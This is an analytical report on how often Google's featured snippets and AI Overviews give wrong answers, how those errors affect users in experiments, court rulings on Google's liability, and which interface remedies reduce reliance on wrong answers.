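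### Errors in answers about health

Agnoli and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, which OpenAI built to test chatbots. For each question, doctors had listed points that a good answer should include and, often, false or dangerous claims that it should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. In an earlier check, it had agreed with doctors slightly more closely than doctors agreed with one another.

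The results can support very different headlines:

- On a general check for factual errors, which applied to 861 overviews, 6.6% failed.
- Of the 2,065 overviews for which doctors had named a particular claim to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such claim.
- Overviews earned only 54.2% of the points available for accuracy.

The general check seems to miss a lot. Of the overviews that passed it, 28% still made a claim the doctors had warned about. For example, one answer recommends a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

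The 22.2% figure does not apply to all health overviews, because doctors tend to name a specific error where they expect one. If none of the other overviews contained a serious error, the share across all of them would be about 13%. The low accuracy score overstates how much the overviews got wrong, since 89% of the lost points were for omissions, and a short overview that omits a detail is not necessarily false. Overviews did better in emergencies, directing people to care with the right urgency in 94.9% of the cases that called for it.

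These questions had a median length of 31 words, far longer than most searches. The team repeated its main analyses with shorter questions and reached the same conclusions.

A wrong number can matter as much as a wrong yes or no, for example if a parent is checking when a baby can start a new food. Hu and colleagues found that most conflicts between an overview and a featured snippet on the same page were over numbers. Of the 322 pages with both, 18.7% had numbers that did not match, and 11.8% had answers that differed in some other important way, such as how serious a risk was. Only 1.8% had opposite answers, all to yes-or-no questions, where they made up 11.1% of the pairs.

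If two answers are true opposites, one must be wrong, but the audit did not check which. It also could not detect cases where both were wrong in the same way. So there is no equivalent of Oumi's 9% for featured snippets. The closest figure is from the earlier test, in which 10% to 15% of search engines' answers to yes-or-no health questions were incorrect, but that test also covered ordinary results.

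### How many snippets can be wrong before they do harm?

People also get wrong answers from ordinary results, so an error rate alone can't show whether prominent answers are harmful. The Decoder noted that Oumi's test had no comparison with ordinary search. The snippet experiment by Bink and colleagues included one, and its results allow a rough estimate of the error rate at which snippets do as much harm as good, though the team did not calculate it.

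After the search, 75.0% of people were right if the snippet was correct, 32.3% if it was incorrect and 65.6% if there was no snippet. If a share *e* of all snippets is wrong, the expected accuracy in percent is

75.0 × (1 − *e*) + 32.3 × *e* = 75.0 − 42.7*e*

This equals 65.6 when *e* is 9.4 divided by 42.7, or 22%. On these figures, snippets help on average if fewer than 22% are wrong.

But people who saw only ordinary results happened to start out ahead. Before the search, 69.8% of them were right, compared with 60.4% of people who later saw a correct snippet and 62.5% of those who later saw an incorrect one. One way to allow for this is to compare how much accuracy changed. It rose by 14.6 points with a correct snippet, fell by 30.2 with an incorrect one and fell by 4.2 with none. The break-even point is then the value of *e* at which 14.6 − 44.8*e* equals −4.2, or 42%.

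That version probably overcorrects, because a group that starts with more right answers can also lose more of them. A better method uses the numbers of people who switched in each direction, calculated earlier from the published statistics. If 63.3% of people started with the right answer on every type of page (the average across the experiment), and people switched at the rates seen on each page, final accuracy would be 62.7% with ordinary results, 75.6% with a correct snippet and 32.6% with an incorrect one. Snippets would then break even with ordinary results if about 30% of them were incorrect.

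The experiment had only 96 participants, so these figures are imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval around the 30% is about 5% to 55%. An error rate of 9% is probably low enough for snippets to help on average, but it could be too high.

### What happens at 9%

The next table applies the experiment's final scores to 1,000 people, 9% of whom get a wrong snippet.

| | People | Right with ordinary results | Right with a snippet |
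|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet is correct | 910 | 597 | 683 |
| Snippet is wrong | 90 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 1,000 | 656 | 712 |

Snippets produce 56 more right answers overall. The gain comes from the 910 people who see a correct snippet. The 90 who see a wrong one get half as many answers right as they would have without it, and nobody can tell beforehand which group they will be in.

Most of the remaining wrong answers, about 227, come from people who saw a correct snippet, while 61 come from people who saw an incorrect one. If all 1,000 people had copied the snippet, 910 would have been right. At this error rate, a warning that made people equally suspicious of every snippet could make their answers less accurate.

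### What could reverse the result

The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly over all questions. Suppose instead that 80% of searches are easy and 2% of their snippets are wrong, while the other 20% are hard and 37% of their snippets are wrong. The average error rate is still 9%. But on the hard questions, expected accuracy with a snippet is 59.2%, about six points lower than without one. On the easy questions, most people would find the answer without a snippet. If snippets raised accuracy there by only one point, the overall effect would be a loss of about half a point.

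There are some signs that errors cluster. The health overviews made many of the mistakes that doctors had predicted. Researchers in Australia found that overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*). Google holds back some of its worst overviews. In the code of results pages, Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that Google had generated but not shown. Only 31% of these agreed with the featured snippet, compared with 67% of the visible ones, and the hidden overviews often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material.

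The experiment's pages were also evenly split between right and wrong results, which real pages seldom are. A wrong snippet may do less harm on a real page, for the reasons given earlier, but a correct one may also do less good, because it often sits above results that would have led people to the same answer. No experiment has measured which of these effects is larger, so the real break-even point could be higher or lower than in the experiment.

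Counting right answers also treats every mistake as equally harmful. In the table, correct snippets add about 86 right answers and wrong ones remove 30. Snippets would therefore do more harm than good if each lost answer harmed people nearly three times as much as each gained answer helped them. That is unlikely for questions about when a museum opened but easy to imagine for drug doses, where a correct snippet may only save someone a phone call to a pharmacist and a wrong one could put them in hospital.

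The calculation is even less certain for AI Overviews. It combines an error rate for overviews with the effects of snippets, because no one in the 2026 trial saw a correct overview. If correct overviews help people less than correct snippets do, the break-even point for overviews would be lower.

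## What harm has been documented outside experiments, and who is liable?

Journalists and researchers have found many false answers displayed prominently in search results, but they can seldom name someone who believed one, let alone someone who lost money or work or was otherwise harmed because of it. A Munich court ruled in May 2026 that Google is directly responsible for false statements in an AI Overview, and Google has said it will appeal.

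A complete case has to establish that Google showed a false answer, that someone believed it, and that someone suffered harm. The person harmed need not be the one who searched. If an AI Overview wrongly describes a shop as dishonest, customers who believe it go elsewhere, and the shop loses their business.

### Presidents in the Ku Klux Klan

In 2017 the historian Peter Shulman was lecturing on the Klan's revival in the 1920s when a student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman thought it unlikely, because Harding had supported anti-lynching laws. A second student then checked his phone and said that Harding and four other presidents had been Klansmen. He had found this in a featured snippet, according to The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news*.

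Google's software had copied the claim from a Nigerian news site, which had republished it from another website. The article's only sources were a Christian nationalist writer and the Klan's site. Shulman said no president had belonged to the Klan, though there is evidence that Harry Truman met Klansmen.

Google showed a false answer, and at least one student seems to have believed it. The harm was slight because a historian in the room corrected the claim and used the episode as a lesson. Someone who asked the same question at home would probably have gone on believing the false answer.

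Google first told The Outline that snippets were matched to queries automatically, that their content came from other sites and that users could report errors. It later removed the snippet and apologised for any offence, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's “One True Answer” problem*. The article also describes a snippet that said Barack Obama was planning a coup and a 2014 snippet that called him king of the United States. After Search Engine Land reported the "king" error, Google began taking the snippet from that report.

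Danny Sullivan, the site's founder, thought most of these errors came from bad choices by Google's software rather than deliberate manipulation. He also saw a problem with relying on users to report the errors, because people who search for whether Obama is planning a coup may be happy to read that he is, and people who would object are unlikely to run the search.

### The fake football player

US prosecutors have charged two men, Daejon Love and Taylor Chan, with wire fraud and conspiracy. Love allegedly met women on dating apps, posing as a San Francisco 49ers player or a rich Swiss property investor, and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. Chan allegedly played his financial adviser. Prosecutors have identified 26 victims and losses of about $1.3 million, according to Hong (2026) in *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash*.

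Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the court filing, which alleges that search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". Love also reportedly posted screenshots of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team.

The filing attributes the false answers to false posts that Love made on social media to impress people. If the screenshots are genuine, he then used the overview as evidence for the posts that had probably produced it. The word "poisoned" suggests that he planted material to fool Google's software, but the filing doesn't accuse him of that. Someone could do it deliberately by publishing false material where a search engine is likely to pick it up.

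If the allegations are true, there were false answers and heavy losses, but there is little evidence that the answers led to the losses. The quoted passage does not identify a woman who believed an overview and then paid. Love allegedly used many other props, including a video of himself signing a purported NFL contract and apps that showed fake bank balances. Prosecutors also say the scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews, so it did not depend on them.

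Still, the women who searched were being careful, and some of them apparently found Love's own story repeated in what looked like an independent source.

### Conspiracy theories and health

Research on conspiracy theories mostly establishes the first fact. For their 2026 study, Kasianenko and colleagues collected Google results for a week in January on two theories. One is that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather, and the other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to monitor and control residents. They compared results for neutral queries with results for queries a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

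Overviews for the believers' queries generally rejected the theories, but often did little more than call them misinformation. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. That category involves some judgement. The researchers' example describes critics' worries about control and surveillance without presenting them as correct.

The researchers ran the searches themselves, so the study can't show whether anyone came to believe a theory. Ordinary results were not reliably better, since some linked to YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the same ideas. Google responded that the vast majority of overviews are accurate and that it uses errors to improve its systems.

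The evidence on health has the same gap. Agnoli and colleagues found many overviews with claims that doctors had warned against, but they sent the questions to Google as a test, and no patient acted on the answers. Reporters have mostly relied on their own searches too. While checking facts for the 2017 article, The Outline's reporter searched for the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on the flavouring MSG and got a snippet from a site that promotes conspiracy theories about it. The reporter recognised the problem, and the snippet was gone within five days.

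The lack of documented victims is only weak evidence that few exist. A person who follows bad health advice may never connect it with later harm. Because overviews change from one search to the next, anyone who did not save a copy would also struggle to prove what they had read.

### When the answer is about you

The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an AI Overview confused him with someone who shared his surname and falsely said he had been convicted of sexual offences. He says he found out after a First Nation (an Indigenous community) cancelled one of his concerts. He sued in February 2026 and is seeking $1.5 million, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

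If his account is right, this case involved a false answer, organisers who believed it and a musician who lost a booking. No court had tested the claim when TechHelp reported it. Nor had a court tested a US federal suit by a company called Wolf River, which is seeking between $110 million and $210 million.

A German court has gone further and ruled on an overview. The case involved a Munich publishing house that runs an online shop. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the shop's name. In January 2026, searching for the name with that word produced overviews that began with "yes" and accused the business of dubious practices, including luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly agreed to. The overviews also advised readers on how to respond.

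The software had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher, according to the judgment, LG München I (2026).

The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

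On 28 May the court issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It was enough that accusations of fraud could seriously damage a company's reputation, so the court did not need evidence that a customer had believed the overview or taken their business elsewhere. The ruling therefore establishes that Google showed false and legally harmful answers, but not that they misled anyone in particular.

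### Google's defence

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only if it ignored a complaint about an obvious violation. It said the publishers' complaints had not shown one. It also said that some of the claims had a basis in bad customer reviews and that the original text no longer appeared.

The court rejected these arguments. Reviews by unknown users did not prove that the accusations were true, and Google had to prove claims this damaging. The text might also reappear, because Google had not given a binding promise to prevent it.

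Google's lawyers also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. Google's help page warns that overviews make mistakes, but the court found that the overviews themselves contained no hint that they might be unreliable. It compared them to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher can be liable for a headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

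Pew's browsing data supports the court on this point, since people rarely clicked the sources that overviews cited. A warning inside the box might have helped Google a little, but probably not enough, because the court held that a statement's maker does not usually escape liability just because the statement can be disproved.

### How this differs from a list of links

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood in the Munich case as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual. German law distinguishes between causing a violation directly and contributing to it indirectly. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court had put search engines in the second category. It reasoned that people can't use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that an operator has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists and can't be expected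 to check every page.

The Munich court gave several reasons for treating an overview differently. Google's AI words and arranges the material in its own way, and in this case it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google can also check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, and people don't need overviews to use a search engine.

It was also unclear who else the publishers could sue, because the cited websites had never linked them to the dubious companies. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

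| What Google shows | How the courts have treated it | When Google has to act |
|---|---|---|
| List of links | Other people's content | After a specific complaint about an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete suggestions | Google's own suggestions, with limited liability | Once it knows of a possible violation |
| AI Overview, in the Munich ruling | Google's own statement | At the latest after a complaint, even if the violation is not obvious |

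The last row is less settled than some headlines suggest. The judges said Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. The judges also did not have to find Google at fault to grant the injunction, and the publishers had not asked for damages.

Google's liability for featured snippets is less clear. Most of the court's reasons would not apply to a copied passage, although Google does choose which passage to show.

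The ruling protects the people and companies that an overview describes. It does not settle whether someone who follows a wrong answer about traction has a claim against Google, because the answer damages nobody's reputation.

### A second German ruling, and the appeal

Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about AI Overviews. A perfume company had objected to overviews that named its brands and directed readers to sellers of cheaper imitations. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks to sell anything of its own, and that a reasonable user would see the text as a search format based on other websites.

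The law firm SKW Schwarz points out in its *KI Flash* (2026) that the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. The courts applied different laws, and the Berlin overviews largely matched the ordinary search results, with a link behind each statement, while the Munich overviews added claims of their own. If that difference determines liability, Google has reason to worry, because researchers have found unsupported claims in overviews on many subjects.

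Another law firm, Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could greatly increase liability and push companies to suppress too much. It also argues that the duty to check an overview after a complaint may matter more to search engines than whose statement the overview is.

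Google told The Decoder in June that the Munich decision was not yet final, that most overviews are accurate and that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has since announced an appeal. The publishers can enforce the injunction in the meantime. If a higher court upholds it, Techdirt suggests, Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company could not do the same because generated answers are its whole service.

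### Other laws

European Union rules played a limited part in the Munich case. The Digital Services Act shields companies that host other people's content, but the court held that it did not protect Google's own statements. The EU's AI Act did not help the publishers because, the court found, it offers at most a complaint to a regulator. The EU's data protection law covers only individuals, not companies.

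In the United States, the main obstacle to such claims is Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. According to *Large Libel Models ruling in Germany allowing liability against Google AI*, Section 230 should not protect a company whose AI generates the text, because the company is at least partly responsible for creating the information. On that reading, Google would be better protected from liability for a featured snippet, which copies another site's words, than for an AI Overview.

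Under AB 316, a law California passed in 2025, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether its system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Someone misled by an overview would therefore still have to show that the answer caused their loss.

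Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but lost the case. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) uses the case to argue that companies should also be held responsible for their AI summaries, because liability is one of the main ways the public can demand accuracy.

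## What makes people less likely to adopt a wrong answer?

In experiments, colouring the doubtful numbers in an AI's answer and linking to real sources have helped people avoid wrong answers. Explanations written by a model mostly make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Vague warnings and search tips have shown little benefit so far.

A remedy should make people adopt fewer wrong answers without putting them off correct ones. Most prominent answers are correct, so a small drop in how often people follow those can undo a large gain on the wrong ones. Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no and 9% of the answers are wrong, the error rate in Oumi's test of AI Overviews. A warning that makes people 30 percentage points less likely to follow the wrong answers doesn't reduce wrong answers overall if it also makes people 3 points less likely to follow the correct ones.

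### Choosing a car with a language model

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, measured how much harm a wrong answer does and then tried to reduce that harm. In their first experiment, people acted as buyers for a delivery business and chose between two cars, such as a Kia Sportage and a Toyota RAV4. The better car had more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer.

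The team recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid jobs. Some used an ordinary search engine that returned links, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences without links. The published statistics imply that the analysis covered 80 of the 90, 51 with the GPT-3.5 tool and 29 with the search engine.

Each participant made five choices. The fifth always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the back seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats folded down.

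| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

When the model was right, people who used it took half as long and were no less accurate. On the last choice, where the model was wrong, using it lowered accuracy by 46 points.

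According to the paper's breakdown, 27 of the 51 people got a wrong answer from the model, and all 27 adopted it. The other 24 (47%) chose correctly because they had worded their queries in ways that produced a correct answer, not because they had spotted the model's mistake. Nobody who got the wrong answer went back to check one of its figures, and people rated the model's results as no less reliable than the search engine's.

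The tool always gave the same reply to the same query, so the answer people got depended on their wording. Most of those misled after a single query had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a correct answer after a single query tended to rephrase it. All 11 people who made four or more queries got correct figures. Asking for one measurement at a time avoided this error, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would avoid others.

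The 46-point gap is wider than the gaps in the snippet and AI Overview experiments. People using the model had no links to open and no ordinary search results below the answer that might contradict it.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use a language model to make three choices between cars. One group saw plain text, another saw doubtful measurements marked in red, and a third saw doubtful measurements in red and more certain ones in green.

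The colours came from the model's probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each word or number that could come next. The tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. The team used GPT-3, an older model, because GPT-3.5 did not provide these probabilities.

On the last choice, where the model was likely to be wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green. The 32-point gain from both colours has a rough 95% confidence interval of 11 to 53 points.

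The coloured highlighting worked by prompting people to search again. Of the 31 people in the two groups with highlighting who began the last choice by asking for a full comparison of the two cars, 15 made a useful follow-up query. On the previous choice, where the model was right, only 5 of 24 did. Checking took extra time, but people did not rate reliability or the overall experience significantly lower.

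The highlighting clearly passed the first test, although more than 40% of people still chose the wrong car. It may also have passed the second, since accuracy on the first two choices was high in all three groups. But the model was usually right and confident on those choices, so people rarely saw a correct number in red, and the experiment can't show how many would have rejected one.

The set-up also made checking unusually effective. The researchers had secretly given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task, so a second query usually fixed the mistake. On a real search engine, a second query might return the same error. Models can also give wrong answers with high confidence, and a wrong number in green could mislead people more than one with no colour.

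*Human Trust in AI Search* found that highlighting lowered trust in AI answers even when it marked some passages as certain. People also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, whereas the car buyers checked more. The car buyers had to make the right decision and could use a search box, while participants in the trust study only had to say how much they trusted what they read. Highlighting may therefore lead people to check an answer if they need it and otherwise to dismiss it.

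### Warnings about the whole page

A search engine can also put a general warning above the results. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, tested such a warning in the last of three experiments, which together had 3,196 participants. Participants saw a page of ten ordinary results for a question about Covid-19, clicked the one they would use, and rated how much they trusted one or more of the results. On some pages, one of the top three results was false.

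Only 2.6% of people who saw a false result clicked it, so they hardly needed a warning. Seeing a false result also didn't lower their trust in the accurate results around it. Moving an accurate result down one place cut the odds of a click by about 16% but didn't change how much people trusted it.

This finding looks far more encouraging than the snippet experiments, but the false results were blatant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wanted claims that people would recognise as false, and for the third experiment they wrote some of their own, such as that Covid is a hoax. Bink and colleagues chose passages that seemed useful, on questions most people couldn't answer. People most need a warning when an error is hard to spot like this, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test such errors.

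The third experiment, with 1,200 people, compared two banners with no banner. Google's own banner, which says that results are changing quickly, had no effect on trust. The researchers' banner, which said that the reputations of the sources were unknown, lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. Too few people rated false results to show whether this banner also lowered trust in them, and trust in false results was already near the bottom of the scale.

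Williams-Ceci and colleagues call this a possible backfire effect. They suggest that a general warning about sources makes people suspicious of everything on the page because it doesn't identify which source to doubt. Studies of general warnings about news have found the same kind of spillover. A red mark on one number avoids this problem.

The team also worried that a warning would make people rely more on easy cues, such as a result's place in the list, but this did not happen. With the source banner, the odds of a click fell by 14% for each place down the page, compared with 21% with Google's banner and 17% with no banner. Only the difference between the two banners was significant. The source banner may have made people a little more willing to look further down the page, which would be a good effect.

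"Backfire" may also be too harsh a word. All the results in this experiment came from websites that most people didn't recognise, and the questions had no settled medical answer. The banner described the sources accurately, and somewhat lower trust was a reasonable reaction, as the researchers partly concede.

Google's real warning banners appear too rarely to do much good or harm. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, in three rounds between October 2023 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner, and nearly all of those banners were only notices that Google had found no good match. A warning that the results might be unreliable appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third, though the quality of the results had hardly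 changed.

Even while Google was using that banner, it appeared inconsistently. On average, 3.2% of the queries that showed it no longer did when Robertson and colleagues searched again about four hours later. A model they trained to recognise poor results flagged 29 to 58 times as many pages as Google did.

### Explanations, passages and links

Other remedies give people information to help them judge the answer themselves. Three experiments measured how often people followed correct answers and how often they followed wrong ones, so their results can be used for both tests.

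*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes a study in which 308 people were given eight hard trivia questions, each with an AI's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly taken from science news articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and the third read an explanation written by a language model.

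In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used entrance exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of the participants. The AI answered half of the problems correctly. The five groups of 25 people included one that saw only the AI's answer, one that also read an argument for it, and one that read arguments both for and against it.

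| Questions | What people saw | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Trivia | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Trivia | Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Trivia | Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Facts from articles | Full article | 91% | 26% |
| Facts from articles | Three passages | 84% | 19% |
| Facts from articles | Model's explanation | 98% | 60% |
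| Exam problems | Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Exam problems | Argument for | 74% | 58% |
| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The figures for facts from articles are our calculation, because the paper gives only overall accuracy and how often people accepted the AI's answers. If *c* is the share of correct answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones, and 70% of answers were correct, then

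0.7*c* + 0.3*w* = share of all answers accepted

0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = accuracy

With the full article, people accepted 71.5% of answers and judged 85.7% correctly, which makes *c* about 91% and *w* about 26%.

### Model-written explanations persuade in both directions

In all three experiments, an explanation supporting the answer made people more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. The rate of following wrong answers rose slightly for trivia and exam problems, but by 33 points for facts from articles.

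Part of that jump may come from the instructions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer. When the answer was wrong, the model usually defended it, though it sometimes objected instead. Because of this description, participants had good reason to treat the explanation as a second opinion, whereas an AI Overview's reasons come from the same system as its answer.

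The explanations also raised trust without raising accuracy. People who read them rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article. Overall accuracy was 80.8% for those who read the explanations and 85.7% for those with the full article, a difference that could be due to chance.

A persuasive explanation can still raise average accuracy if few answers are wrong. Based on the figures in the table, people would judge more answers correctly with a model's explanation than with the full article if fewer than about 18% of the answers were wrong. At an error rate of 9%, the explanation would raise overall accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. But it would also more than double the share of wrong answers that people accepted, so it would be a bad choice where errors are dangerous.

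Arguments on both sides look more promising. People who read them followed more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. But Palod and colleagues had only 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, so the 7-point drop in how often people followed wrong answers could easily be due to chance. They call this the only format that improved both rates, although in their figures, summaries of the model's reasoning did too. People who read the summaries followed 66% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones.

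Arguments against a correct answer might also make people who already know it doubt it. Among participants who said they knew the solution to a problem, accuracy was 61.5% when they saw arguments on both sides and 80.0% when they saw only the answer. Each group had at most 25 people, so this is only weak evidence that the arguments reduced accuracy.

### Do links and passages do better?

On the trivia questions, adding links reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed by 10 percentage points and slightly raised the share of correct answers they followed. When people had both links and explanations, they followed 77% of wrong answers, almost the same as when they had neither. AI Overviews usually give both, so their links may help less than the result for links alone suggests.

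People rejected the AI's wrong answer more often when they clicked a link (37.0% of the time) than when they had links but ignored them (24.2%). Some of that gap may be because more careful participants were more likely to click. Even after opening a source, people still gave the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link.

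People were less likely to adopt a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They followed 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. The contradictions were unplanned and appeared in explanations for only three questions, so the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

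People who saw three passages from the source accepted fewer wrong answers than people who had the full article, but they also accepted fewer correct ones, by about 7 points in each case. When most answers are right, this means they lose more correct answers than they avoid wrong ones. They were faster, averaging 33 seconds per answer compared with 46 for people with the full article. The passages worked best for simple facts. For summaries and lists, the evidence was sometimes spread across more of the article than three passages could cover, and people may have rejected answers they couldn't confirm.

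Participants in this experiment had to check answers, and Irons and colleagues excluded those who barely opened the supporting material. The results therefore show how useful the material is to people who read it, but not how many searchers would read it.

### Links can raise trust when they shouldn't

A link is a poor sign that an answer is true. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, links made people trust AI answers more, and the increase was just as large when the links were broken or the references invented. Links raised trust most among people with less education. The study didn't test people's beliefs, but it suggests that links could make a wrong answer more convincing to the many readers who never open them.

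Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that people were more likely to trust the better-sourced of two AI responses when accurate notes described where each came from or what it left out. Crowd workers compared pairs of responses, one well sourced and the other drawn from weak material or from the model's memory. They chose the response they trusted more, then chose again after the researchers added the notes. They picked the better-sourced response in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

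The notes were very direct. Some stated that a response had no traceable origin, which made it nearly obvious which of the two responses was worse. The study also had only 21 participants, six of whom made 60% of the comparisons. Some participants said that sources didn't matter for questions of opinion, such as the best Marvel film.

A search engine could use this remedy only if it could identify which of its statements lacked support. Agnoli and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes finds its links after writing the answer. If so, a label that left this out would be misleading.

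### Teaching people to check

*Can You Tell Me?* used a chatbot to coach people in lateral reading just before a search, with unclear results. *Althea* (Rani et al., 2026) reviews research showing that professional fact-checkers, who read laterally, do much better than novices. Teaching people to evaluate sources works, though the benefit fades without practice.

Looking up a false news story can also make people more likely to believe it. Aslett and colleagues found this in a series of studies, and Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025). Aslett and colleagues attributed this to people copying distinctive words from the story into the search box, which leads them to unreliable sites that repeat it.

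In a new analysis of 765 queries about misleading articles, 46.3% came from people who went on to believe the article. Their queries shared more words with the headline. People who recognised the article as false made slightly more queries (an average of 1.82 against 1.53), and their results came from more reputable sites. However, they may have been suspicious from the start and chosen different words for that reason.

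The usual advice is to search in one's own words and try more than one query. The car buyers who pasted in the question had a similar problem with the language model. But tips like this had little effect when Elsweiler and colleagues built them into a search page and tested them on users. People who read through the list of results did seem to write better queries afterwards. The 765 queries were all about misleading articles, so they don't show whether the same habits help people accept true ones.

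Longer lessons might work better than tips. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short workshop improved how pupils aged about 13 to 15 managed their use of a language model in science exercises. The study began with 162 pupils at one French school. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The study mainly measured how pupils used the model, and more careful use doesn't guarantee better answers.

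Feedback on correctness did change whom people followed in the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues, but a search engine can rarely provide it.

### Leaving the answer out

When a search engine has low confidence in an answer, it can leave out the featured snippet or AI Overview and show only ordinary results. This prevents users from adopting a wrong answer from the snippet or overview, but it also hides some correct answers.

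In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model had low confidence in its answers to 122 questions. Hiding all of those answers would avoid 76 errors but also lose 46 correct answers.

The snippet experiment suggests that a wrong snippet lowers accuracy by about 30 points compared with ordinary results, and a correct one raises it by about 13. At those rates, if 122 people each searched for one of these questions, hiding the answers would keep about 23 of them from making a mistake and cause about 6 to miss a right answer. Hiding the answers helps more people than it harms here because 62% of the answers were wrong, well above the earlier break-even point of about 30%.

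Whether hiding low-confidence snippets helps depends on how well the search engine can identify the wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 1,000 snippets are wrong, and the search engine hides the 100 with the lowest confidence scores. If 40 of those 100 are wrong, about four more people end up with the right answer than if nothing were hidden. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy and only nine are wrong, about nine fewer people do.

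The study of low-confidence answers also found evidence against hiding them. Seeing the model's two leading answers, instead of working alone, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy was 5.3 points higher, which could be due to chance, so there was no sign of harm. Two competing answers may encourage comparison in a way that a single box does not. Google once considered showing several snippets at once for a similar reason, but no experiment has compared this approach with hiding a doubtful snippet.

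There is some evidence that Google holds answers back. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, researchers ran 11,372 queries in seven countries and got overviews for 51% of health queries but only 1% of those that mentioned Covid. The wording of the queries can't explain this, since even searches for a particular website produced an overview 4% of the time. Google seems to have restricted overviews on Covid as a whole rather than withholding only doubtful answers about it.

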